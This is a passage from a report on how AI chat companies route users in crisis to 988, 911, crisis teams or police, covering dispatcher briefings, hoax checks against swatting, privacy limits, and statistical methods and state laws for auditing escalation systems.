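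988 still routes texts by area code and web chats by the zip code the user types in. National carriers must start sending georouting data with texts by April 2027, and smaller carriers by October 2028, but in March 2026 there were no plans to change how chats are routed. If the man in Ohio had kept a Texas phone number, his call would probably go to a centre in Ohio and his text to one in Texas. A chatbot that suggests texting 988 should warn users that their text may go to a centre in another state, and one that links to the web chat should remind them to enter the zip code where they are now.

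A 988 counsellor who decides to send help first asks the caller for an address. If the caller won't give one, the counsellor can call the 911 centre and pass on the caller's phone number. The centre or the police can then make an emergency request to the phone company for the phone's location. If the person used web chat instead, the centre and the police may have only a zip code and an IP address.

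### Getting the call to the right place

If a reviewer in San Francisco dials 911, a dispatcher in San Francisco answers. To reach the centre that covers the user's address, the reviewer needs that centre's ten-digit emergency number. A company should compile a directory of these numbers and test them before an emergency.

It is harder to reach emergency services in another country. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to police, the German news site heise online asked in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* whether that meant police where the user was or where the company was. The site thought that reaching the user's local police would require the user to share their location.

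To respond to a suicide attempt abroad, the company needs a direct number for the local ambulance service. Without one, it can only talk to the user, help them call an ambulance and contact anyone they have named.

The figures below estimate how long each step takes. The 60 minutes is OpenAI's target for reviewing Trusted Contact cases, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Urgent case, address confirmed | Ordinary queue, address unknown |
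|---|---|---|
| Human review | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Finding the address | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Reaching the right 911 centre | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Ambulance journey | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 19 minutes | 110 minutes |

The 91-minute difference arises entirely before the ambulance sets off. A company can save far more time by putting reported overdoses first in the queue and asking for an address early than by finding a faster crew.

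### Whom to try first

The list below starts with the contact that leaves the user most in control and ends with the one most likely to use force. Contacting any of the last four normally requires either the user's consent or a case that meets the criteria for acting without it.

| Contact | Reason for its place | Move on if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crisis counsellor, by warm handoff | The user takes part, and a trained person can judge the danger | The user refuses, nobody answers or the danger grows |
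| 2. Trusted contact | The user chose this person, who may be able to come over and remove the pills | There is no contact, they don't reply within minutes, or they may be a danger to the user |
| 3. Mobile crisis team | It can help in person, usually without police | No team is on duty, it is too far away, or the user needs medical treatment |
| 4. Ambulance | It can treat an overdose or injury | The crew can't get in or can't enter safely |
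| 5. Co-responder team | The officer can deal with a weapon and the clinician can talk to the user | No team is available in time |
| 6. Police | They can stop an attack or force a door | |

A company shouldn't always work through this list one by one. If the user has taken an overdose, it should request an ambulance immediately and try the counsellor and trusted contact while the crew is on its way. If the user is about to attack someone, it should call the police first.

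The chatbot should suggest a crisis counsellor before a friend because counsellors are trained and available at any hour, but a user who would rather talk to their sister should be able to choose her. Before connecting a user to the 988 crisis line, the chatbot should explain that 988 may send emergency help without the user's consent.

A handoff to 988 can fail because nobody answers. In September 2025, 988 answered about 90% of calls nationally, but the rate in individual states went as low as 57%. The chatbot should therefore stay with the user until a counsellor answers. Phoning is usually better for a user who can bear to speak, because waits for texts and chats are less predictable.

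Police don't always have to go when a person has a weapon. Hepburn reports in *911–988 Interoperability Requires Improved Tracking and Federal Framework* that, under its rules, Los Angeles County sends a call to a crisis line if the person has a weapon but is alone. Houston's programme for diverting mental-health calls from police disregards a weapon that nobody is wielding or that the person can put away. The weapon could endanger a crew at the door but not a counsellor on the phone. The chatbot should find out whether anyone else is there and whether the user will put the weapon out of reach, for instance by locking it away and giving someone else the key.

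### Can a company ask for help without police?

An AI system can ask for a mental-health response, but only some places can provide one. In Austin, Des Moines, Houston and Tucson, mental-health professionals work inside the 911 centre, and call takers ask whether the caller needs police, fire, an ambulance or a mental-health response.

Other centres can adapt sample rules that the National Emergency Number Association, a membership body for the 911 field, released in early 2025. As Hepburn describes them, the rules sort calls into four levels:

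| Level | Sample response |
|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Transfer to 988 |
| 2. Moderate | Transfer to 988 or send a mobile crisis team |
| 3. Urgent | Transfer to 988 or send a mobile crisis team |
| 4. Emergent | Send traditional first responders, with or without a mobile crisis team |

The sample decision tree also recommends diverting people who want to speak to a mobile crisis team, if they are not a threat to themselves or others. If a company overrides refusals only when a user is at imminent risk, those users would probably count as level 4. The company would then be asking for a team without police in the cases where a 911 centre is least likely to send one.

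The company has a better chance of getting a crisis team sent if it acts early, while the danger is lower and the user may still agree. It can call the local team directly or go through a 988 centre that can send one. If possible, the user should make the request or join the call, because some programmes turn down requests from third parties, as Louisville's did in Kabira Yakini's case.

Police may come even if the caller asks 911 only for medical help. In many places, an ambulance crew waits nearby until officers have declared the scene of a suicide call safe. The caller can remove some of the reasons for sending an officer by explaining that the man has swallowed pills, has not mentioned a weapon, and has a flatmate who can open the door. The caller should also ask whether police are coming, so that the chatbot can tell the man.

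The association's document includes practice scenarios for 911 and 988 centres to work through together. In one, a caller who has taken a potentially lethal dose hangs up on 988, and the agencies have to decide who rings back. An AI company should likewise decide who contacts a user who stops replying during a handoff.

### What to tell the dispatcher

A dispatcher needs a short account that separates what the user wrote from what the company has guessed. It should cover:

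- **The danger.** What the user wrote and when, what they have taken or done, and when they did it.
- **The place.** The address and how the company got it.
- **Weapons.** Whether the user mentioned one, denied having one or was never asked.
- **Other people.** Whether children, a partner or anyone else is there.
- **Communication.** The user's language, and any deafness, autism or other condition that could make them slow to follow an order.
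- **The request.** The kind of responder the company wants and why.
- **What is unknown.** Anything important that the company couldn't establish.
- **Contact.** A number that someone will answer, and whether the user is still typing.

For the man in Ohio, the reviewer might say:

> "I work for an AI chat service and I'm calling about a man at this address. At 12:14 he wrote that he had swallowed the pills on his desk. We can't confirm that. He gave us the address this afternoon and told us tonight that he's at home. Please send an ambulance. He hasn't mentioned a gun or a knife, but we haven't asked. His flatmate is there and can open the door. Officers handcuffed him in an earlier crisis, so we're asking for a response without armed police. If officers have to come, please let the medics speak to him first. He's writing in English, and we don't know of any disability. He's still replying.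 You can ring me back on this number."

The reviewer should never report "he hasn't mentioned a weapon" as "he is unarmed". Saying he is unarmed might get a gentler response, but it could also send a crew into a room where there is a gun. If there is time, the chatbot should ask the user about weapons before the call.

The reviewer should also leave out the software's confidence score, although the data message proposed in the Police1 column would include one. The score is less informative than the user's own words, and a dispatcher who reads "97%" may take it as the chance that the user will die, when it may only measure how closely those words resemble suicidal talk.

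Language and disability affect the choice of responder as well as the message. According to GAO, 988 has interpreters for more than 240 languages and takes videophone calls from deaf people. It also offers calls, texts and chats in Spanish, but the national backup centres work only in English, so Spanish speakers stay in the queue however long the wait is. A company that transfers a Spanish-speaking user to 988 should be ready to stay with them while they wait.

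### How much of the chat to share

If a man has overdosed, the ambulance crew needs to know what he took, when he took it and how to reach him, but doesn't need a transcript or details such as what he wrote about his divorce. A counsellor can use a fuller summary, which the user should be able to read and correct before the company sends it. A trusted contact needs to know how urgent the situation is, including whether the user may already have acted, but not the rest of the conversation.

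Police investigating a threat to somebody else need more information, because they may arrest the user based on it. In Florida, police arrested a 25-year-old man after OpenAI reported that he had told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that his plan included places she often went. He was sentenced to eight years' probation. An alert should include details like these places because police can use them to protect the person threatened.

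### The Brazilian case

The case of the Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son shows how much depends on the information in the first report. According to Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026), OpenAI's report passed through the FBI and Brazil's Ministry of Justice to the civil police in the state of Espírito Santo, who arrested him in a rural area on 19 June 2026. A police official said the killing was planned for the next day.

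According to the police official, the man wrote that he was hiring a gunman to kill the boy, with whom he had no contact. Police say his motive was to stop paying child support. They also say he wrote that he had a gun, rope and cyanide and wanted to attack schools and churches. He told them he had never intended to kill the child.

Published accounts differ about the rest of the plan. Rijo, citing a news report, mentions police officers as targets, not schools or churches. An AI-written summary in an incident database, OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), adds that the man discussed harming himself. If that is right, the officers who went to arrest him also needed to know that he might be suicidal. The differences may come from how journalists and software summarised the case, but similar differences can arise when one agency summarises a file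 for the next.

The police official said the file contained "conversations" and gave officers enough to act on. That account doesn't establish whether the file included ChatGPT's replies, which the defence complained were missing.

The chatbot's replies could change the meaning of what he wrote. A man who writes "a gun" may have raised the subject himself, or he may be answering the chatbot's question about what weapon a character in his story would use. Neither the FBI nor the ministry could restore that context if OpenAI had left it out. When a company reports a threat, it should send both sides of the relevant exchanges, with times, and include anything that makes the threat less credible. It should preserve the rest of the conversation in case a court needs it. Sending both sides exposes more of the user's private life, but leaving out evidence in the user's favour could contribute to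 them being jailed.

Particle News, an aggregator, reports a similar chain of alerts in France that ended differently. A 37-year-old man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, and the FBI alerted French police through Pharos, a national portal for reporting illegal online content. RAID, a police tactical unit, arrested him in April 2026. Officers found no weapon and prosecutors dropped the case, but he was then hospitalised involuntarily. The prosecutor said he had a history of psychiatric problems. If the conversation contained signs of illness, the alert should have mentioned them so that police could consider bringing a clinician.

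### False reports meant to send police to someone's door

Swatting means making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone else's home. In 2017, during a quarrel between online gamers, a man in Los Angeles falsely reported a killing and hostage-taking at an address in Wichita, Kansas. The intended victim no longer lived there, and police shot and killed a resident, Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the quarrel.

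If an AI service can call 911, someone could open an account in an enemy's name, fake an emergency, and have the company make the call. The company's involvement might make the story more believable.

The best check is to compare the address with something the attacker can't easily fake, such as the billing address, the device's location or a conversation from weeks earlier. The reviewer can also ring the phone number on the account. But a check like this will also fail for many people who are telling the truth. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 reported overdoses are hoaxes, and that the address check passes 70% of the genuine reports and 5% of the hoaxes:

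| Result of the check | Genuine reports | Hoaxes | Share that are hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 686 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fail | 294 | 19 | 6% |

Even among reports that fail the check, 94% are genuine, so a failed check is a poor reason to withhold an ambulance from somebody who may be dying. When a check fails, the company has good reason to warn the dispatcher that it can't confirm who is typing or where they are, and that the report could be a hoax. An ambulance crew sent to the wrong house will usually do less harm than police officers sent there expecting a gunman.

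A user may also report that somebody else is in danger, for example that an ex-girlfriend is about to kill herself. The company should not pass this report on as if it came from her. The chatbot can help the user call 911 or 988, so that the dispatcher or counsellor can question the user directly.

Finally, a hoaxer could skip the chatbot and phone a 911 centre pretending to work for the AI company. Companies should give 911 centres a number, staffed at all hours, that dispatchers can ring to confirm a report is real. If the report describes an overdose, the dispatcher can send an ambulance and check while it is on the way.

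## How to audit an escalation system

Auditors of an escalation system should follow cases from the user's first worrying message to what happened when somebody arrived, and then ask the user whether the intervention helped. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures an outsider would need to do this, and the reports that California will require from July 2027 won't include them either.

The auditor also has to look at people for whom the company did nothing, because a missed case may leave no trace at the company, while an unnecessary visit leaves a record and perhaps a complaint.

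### The steps of an audit

1. **Read the written policy.** The auditor checks who may decide to contact somebody, on what criteria, and whether the company has told users the same thing. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI mentions "structured criteria" for serious cases but doesn't set them out, so only somebody with inside access could check whether staff follow them. The post lets users appeal against a ban but mentions no appeal against a referral to police.
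2. **Test before release.** The test should run from a staged conversation to a practice call with a 911 centre that has agreed to take part. A benchmark score for the chatbot's replies covers only the start of that chain. When the company changes its detector, it can run the new one silently beside the old one for a few weeks and have staff read the cases on which they differ.
3. **Inspect the logs of live decisions.** Each entry should hold the messages the reviewers saw, the gentler steps the chatbot offered, each reviewer's separate decision and the times. The auditor, not the company, should draw the sample, and it should include flags that reviewers dismissed. Dispatches without consent are serious enough that the auditor should read all of them.
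4. **Follow up the outcomes.** The auditor finds out who came, what they did and how the person was some weeks later.
5. **Publish.** The company releases the figures, the errors the auditor found and what it has changed because of them.

A first audit at OpenAI would mostly cover notices to trusted contacts and parents, and referrals over violence, because the company apparently does not send anyone to suicidal adults.

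### The figures to ask for

A count means little without the number it came from, so the auditor should ask for both.

| Figure | Divide it by |
|---|---|
| Users whose chats the software flagged | All users whose chats it scanned |
| Flagged users whose chats a person reviewed | Flagged users |
| Users whose cases reviewers escalated, by type of step | Reviewed users |
| Users whom the chatbot or staff asked for consent | Escalated users |
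| Users who agreed | Users asked |
| Contacts made: counsellor, trusted contact, parent, crisis team, ambulance, police | Escalated users |
| Responders who actually came, by type | Requests for a responder |
| Force, restraint, transport and involuntary hospitalisation, each separately | Visits with a known outcome, with the number unknown beside it |
| People who later said the step helped or harmed them | People interviewed, with the number approached beside it |

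The company should also report how long the review, the call and the arrival each came after the first message that showed danger. An average can hide the worst delays, so the auditor should ask for the median time and the times for the slowest tenth of cases.

Unknown outcomes can make a company look better than it is. Suppose it sends help to 200 people, learns what happened to 120 of them, and finds that 30, or 25% of the known cases, went to hospital involuntarily. The true figure for all 200 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 80 went, to 55%, if all of them did. A company that divides 30 by 200 will report 15%, and the fewer outcomes it learns, the lower its reported rate will be.

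The reviewer can learn the outcome much more easily by asking the dispatcher for an incident number during the call. Without one, somebody has to match records afterwards, and the MindSite and Medill reporters who tried that with 100 cities got usable records from only 16. Hospitals generally can't tell a company what happened to a patient, so much of the remaining information has to come from the user.

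Interviewers who don't work for the company should contact people about two weeks after the visit and again at three months. They should ask about the visit and whether the person would tell a chatbot the same thing again. The answers would start to replace the guess about lost trust that the threshold calculation uses. The interviewers should also contact some people whose cases the reviewers chose not to escalate.

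Auditors need to break down each figure by age, place and, where known, race. A company shouldn't guess a user's race from their writing, but the interviewer can ask. Public crisis services already collect much of this data. According to NRI, 44 states record the age, gender and race of people who contact crisis lines, and 30 could report how often those contacts led to police being called or sent (1.4% on average). They record less about results, and only nine states measure whether their services reduce police dispatches.

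### What 200 dispatches can show

Suppose a company sends help to 200 people and none of them dies. How high could the true death rate still be?

If each dispatch carries a risk r, the chance of seeing no deaths in n dispatches is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large r could be before that chance falls to 5%. The answer is close to a simple formula, known as the rule of three:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n = 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

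A policy that caused an average of one death per 100 dispatches would therefore pass this test about 13% of the time, by producing no deaths in 200 dispatches.

The table applies the same reasoning to harms that differ widely in frequency. It uses the Indianapolis rate of involuntary hospital stays and rough national rates of police use of force per mental-health call. The people a company reports may face higher risks than these.

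| Harm | Assumed rate | Expected in 200 dispatches | Chance of seeing none | Dispatches without one needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary hospital stay | 25% | 50 | Almost nil | 11 |
| Non-fatal police force | 1 in 1,500 | 0.13 | 88% | About 4,500 |
| Killing by police | 5 in a million | 0.001 | 99.9% | About 600,000 |

No chatbot company is likely to reach 600,000 dispatches. Even the Veterans Crisis Line, which arranged 60,551 in a year, would need about ten years without a police killing to rule out that rate. A company's announcement that nobody has died after its calls is therefore very weak evidence about how dangerous police responses are.

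Auditors can learn more from common outcomes. If 50 of 200 people are taken to hospital against their will, the true rate probably lies between 19% and 31%. That is precise enough to show that this happens often, but not to detect a modest improvement. If the company changed its policy and sent help to another 200 people, the rate would have to fall by around 12 percentage points for the auditor to have a good chance of noticing.

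Rates for small groups are even less certain. If 30 of the 200 people were Black, an observed rate of 25% among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 40%. An audit of a sample like that could find no significant racial difference even if one exists.

Pooling data across companies would help auditors, particularly in comparing deaths after the visit. An auditor would need about 2,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Allegheny County (11 deaths per 1,000 versus 21).

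Companies would have to agree on definitions before pooling data. Unlike the 988 Lifeline's form, their form should count police, ambulances and mobile crisis teams separately from the start.

### Looking for missed cases

Reading a sample of the chats the software didn't flag is a poor way to find the people it missed, because there are so many unflagged chats. In the earlier illustration, the detector missed 15 of the 1,500 users who would die that week, among roughly 799 million unflagged users, or one in 53 million. An auditor who read the chats of 10,000 unflagged users would have about one chance in 5,000 of finding any of the 15.

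A broader target improves the odds, but not by enough. If the software missed a tenth of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's weekly estimate, there would be about one missed case for every 6,700 unflagged users. An auditor who read 10,000 unflagged users' chats, at five minutes per user, would spend 833 hours and could expect to find one or two missed cases. The auditor would also have a 22% chance of finding none, which a company could present as a clean result.

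An auditor can find missed cases more efficiently by starting with the chats most likely to contain them. A second, more sensitive model can pick out unflagged chats that look worrying, as in the audit of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues. If it picked out a million users and caught half of the 120,000 missed cases, reading the chats of 1,000 of those users would turn up about 60 misses. The auditor can also read chats that scored just below the cut-off and those that users or relatives complained about. A small random sample is still worth reading, since two models trained on similar text may both miss the same people.

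Death records would show an auditor which users had died, which reading alone can't reliably do. In the United States, researchers can apply to match names and birth dates against the National Death Index, a federal file of death records. In the illustration, about 164 of the people who died were missed by the software or dismissed by a reviewer. A complete match would let the auditor go directly to their accounts instead of searching for them among 800 million.

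Matching would also measure the chance of death that the threshold depends on. If 10,000 users had stated an intention, a time and means within reach, and 100 of them had died within a week, the risk would be 1%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. Some survivors would be alive because somebody helped them, so the risk without help would be higher.

The method has large gaps. Many accounts have no real name, some suicides are recorded as accidents, and the records don't show attempts that people survived. A death also doesn't prove that a reviewer made a mistake, because the person may have been in no immediate danger on Monday, then lost a job and died on Friday.

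### Checking the reviewers

A second reviewer should regularly decide a sample of cases without seeing the original decision. The auditor then has to correct their agreement for luck. Suppose each reviewer escalates 5% of cases and they agree on 95% of them. That sounds excellent, but two people who escalated 5% of cases at random would agree 90.5% of the time, mostly on cases where neither did anything. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is:

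kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

The reviewers are therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The validation of VERA-MH is a useful model for this kind of check. Bentley and colleagues didn't tell the clinicians which chatbot they were rating, and measured their agreement again after every 30 conversations to check whether their standards had drifted. The clinicians' agreement of 0.77 exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.70 on a similar scale, but the three who rated each conversation were unanimous on only 336 of 450 ratings. A company should expect its reviewers to disagree on many cases, and should look at what those cases have in common.

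Assigning cases to reviewers at random also helps. If one reviewer escalates 10% of 500 cases and a colleague escalates 3% of another 500, the difference almost certainly comes from the reviewers rather than the cases. With enough cases, an auditor could compare what later happened to the two groups, as Emanuel and colleagues did with strict and lenient doctors. This comparison would provide some of the first real evidence on whether escalation helps.

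Reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so the auditor needs staged cases with an answer that experts have settled beforehand. Reviewers should know that the company uses such cases, but not which ones they are. They might include:

- a user who has taken an overdose and gives an address
- a novelist who wants a suicide note for a character
- a joke or song lyric that sounds like a threat
- a teenager who says that the linked parent is violent
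- a new account that reports an emergency at an enemy's address

In the last case, a reviewer who ignored the report would fail the test. The person who places calls must be able to recognise a staged case, so that the exercise stops before it reaches a real 911 centre.

To test for dialect bias, the auditor can write the same message in two varieties of English and send the versions to different reviewers. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, reviewers escalate only the African American English version in 30 and only the standard English version in ten. If dialect made no difference, a split that uneven would occur in about two of every thousand audits. People who speak the dialect should write the messages, because a clumsy imitation would not test how reviewers respond to the dialect itself.

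The rule of three also applies to staged cases. A team that catches all 100 staged overdoses in a test could still miss up to 3% of similar cases.

### What companies and states publish

OpenAI regularly publishes figures on what authorities ask of it, but not on what it does on its own initiative. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content, such as conversations, and 620 for other account data, up from 75 and 224 in the previous six months. It also lists the 28 emergency requests. The page gives the number of reports OpenAI sent to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, 126,597, but has no count of self-harm flags, human reviews, notices to trusted contacts or referrals to police.

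OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report may fill part of this gap. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, with further editions every six months. According to Rijo, OpenAI says it will explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence and "other community safety issues", and will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". It hasn't listed the measures it will report, or committed to breaking referrals down by country, counting the chats it ends automatically or saying how often its reviewers are wrong. It is also unclear whether the report will cover suicide.

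Readers would learn little from another count of referrals unless OpenAI also reported how many cases reviewers had considered and how many referrals turned out to be harmless.

California's SB 243 will produce a count of suicide-related referrals, but it won't be very useful. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The office will post data from the reports online. Because the count is of notifications, a user who sees the same banner ten times apparently adds ten. A rise could mean more people in distress, more users, or software that triggers more easily. The report must contain "only the information listed" (LegiScan), so a company that wants to disclose the number of users, or what happened to them, will have to publish it elsewhere.

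According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would also have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to submit to regular outside audits.

Most state chatbot laws with a suicide protocol have a similar reporting duty. Hanson points out that they share a flaw, which is that a company can count only the cases its software detects. In one test, a chatbot treated a remark about recently wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The count would leave out a case like that, so a low number could mean either that few users are in crisis or that the software misses many who are.

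Adam's Law goes further for children by requiring independent audits. The first audit of existing chatbots is due by 1 January 2029, with another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor must describe the company's crisis protocol, its internal controls and any material departure from the law. The company sends a summary to the Attorney General and posts a high-level version online, but the full report stays confidential (GovBuddy).

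These audits will test whether a company obeys the law. A working link to 988 can be enough to comply, so an audit could find full compliance without establishing whether the child got help. The audits won't cover adults. The version of the bill in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) would have made the audits annual and let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated audit data, but the final law has neither provision.

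Two smaller duties may help auditors. From July 2027, operators must let outsiders report child-safety incidents directly to them, and the Attorney General must set up a public complaints system by the start of 2028. Parents may use these channels to report cases that the software missed.

### Letting an outsider read private chats

An auditor who can't read conversations has to take the company's word for what they contained. But users may have told nobody else what they wrote, and few expected a stranger to read it to check a reviewer's work. The random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would expose thousands of people's private lives to find one or two missed cases. Targeted sampling is better for both privacy and statistics.

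Removing names doesn't fully solve the privacy problem. Hanson notes that stripping the 18 identifiers listed in American health-privacy rules often removes the context needed to understand a message, while keeping that context can make the writer recognisable. The auditor can use redacted chats for most of the work, but a few vetted people should be able to open the originals when a decision depends on a redacted detail.

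Auditors should do this on the company's systems, without copying anything. Adam's Law lets operators restrict note-taking and insist that auditors work on site. Those limits protect users, but a company could use them to make an audit difficult, so the contract should guarantee that auditors can take away their counts, findings and short anonymised descriptions of errors. The law gives auditors "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the job but doesn't specify whether that includes conversations.

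Matching users with death records needs a similar separation, because the body that does the matching needs names and birth dates but not what anyone wrote. In published tables, the company can merge or hide any category with fewer than about ten people, because classmates may be able to identify someone from an entry like "one 15-year-old in this county". The auditor should still see the full table.

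Keeping chats long enough to audit them also puts users at risk, since a leak would seriously harm them. Adam's Law already requires operators to keep some children's chats. For adults, a company could keep escalated cases and a sample of the rest for a fixed period, with no access for staff who work on advertising or train models.

California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that state law requires (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The first audits under Adam's Law are due by the same date, so many companies may hire an auditor before the register opens.

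Registration won't guarantee that an auditor understands suicide or emergency dispatch. A suitable team would include a clinician with crisis-line experience, a former 911 dispatcher, a statistician and somebody who has had police sent to them in a crisis. An accounting firm could check that the logs are complete, but it would need such a team to judge whether the decisions were sound.

Advocacy groups can test chatbots without a company's permission. In October 2026, Common Sense Media reported that protections OpenAI had promised in its teen version of ChatGPT weren't working (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Earlier that year, the group had joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots that the two later dropped. The partnership evidently didn't stop the group from criticizing OpenAI, but auditors should disclose such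 ties. Outside testers can't see what the company's reviewers decided, or why.

Money is the more common threat to independence, because the company usually pays for the audit. Adam's Law has a fallback clause that forbids a company to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but it applies only if AB 1405 doesn't take effect in time. Any contract for an escalation audit should contain the same rule. An auditor who hopes to be rehired also has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better still if a state health department or a university picked the auditor, held the pooled data and decided when the contract ended.
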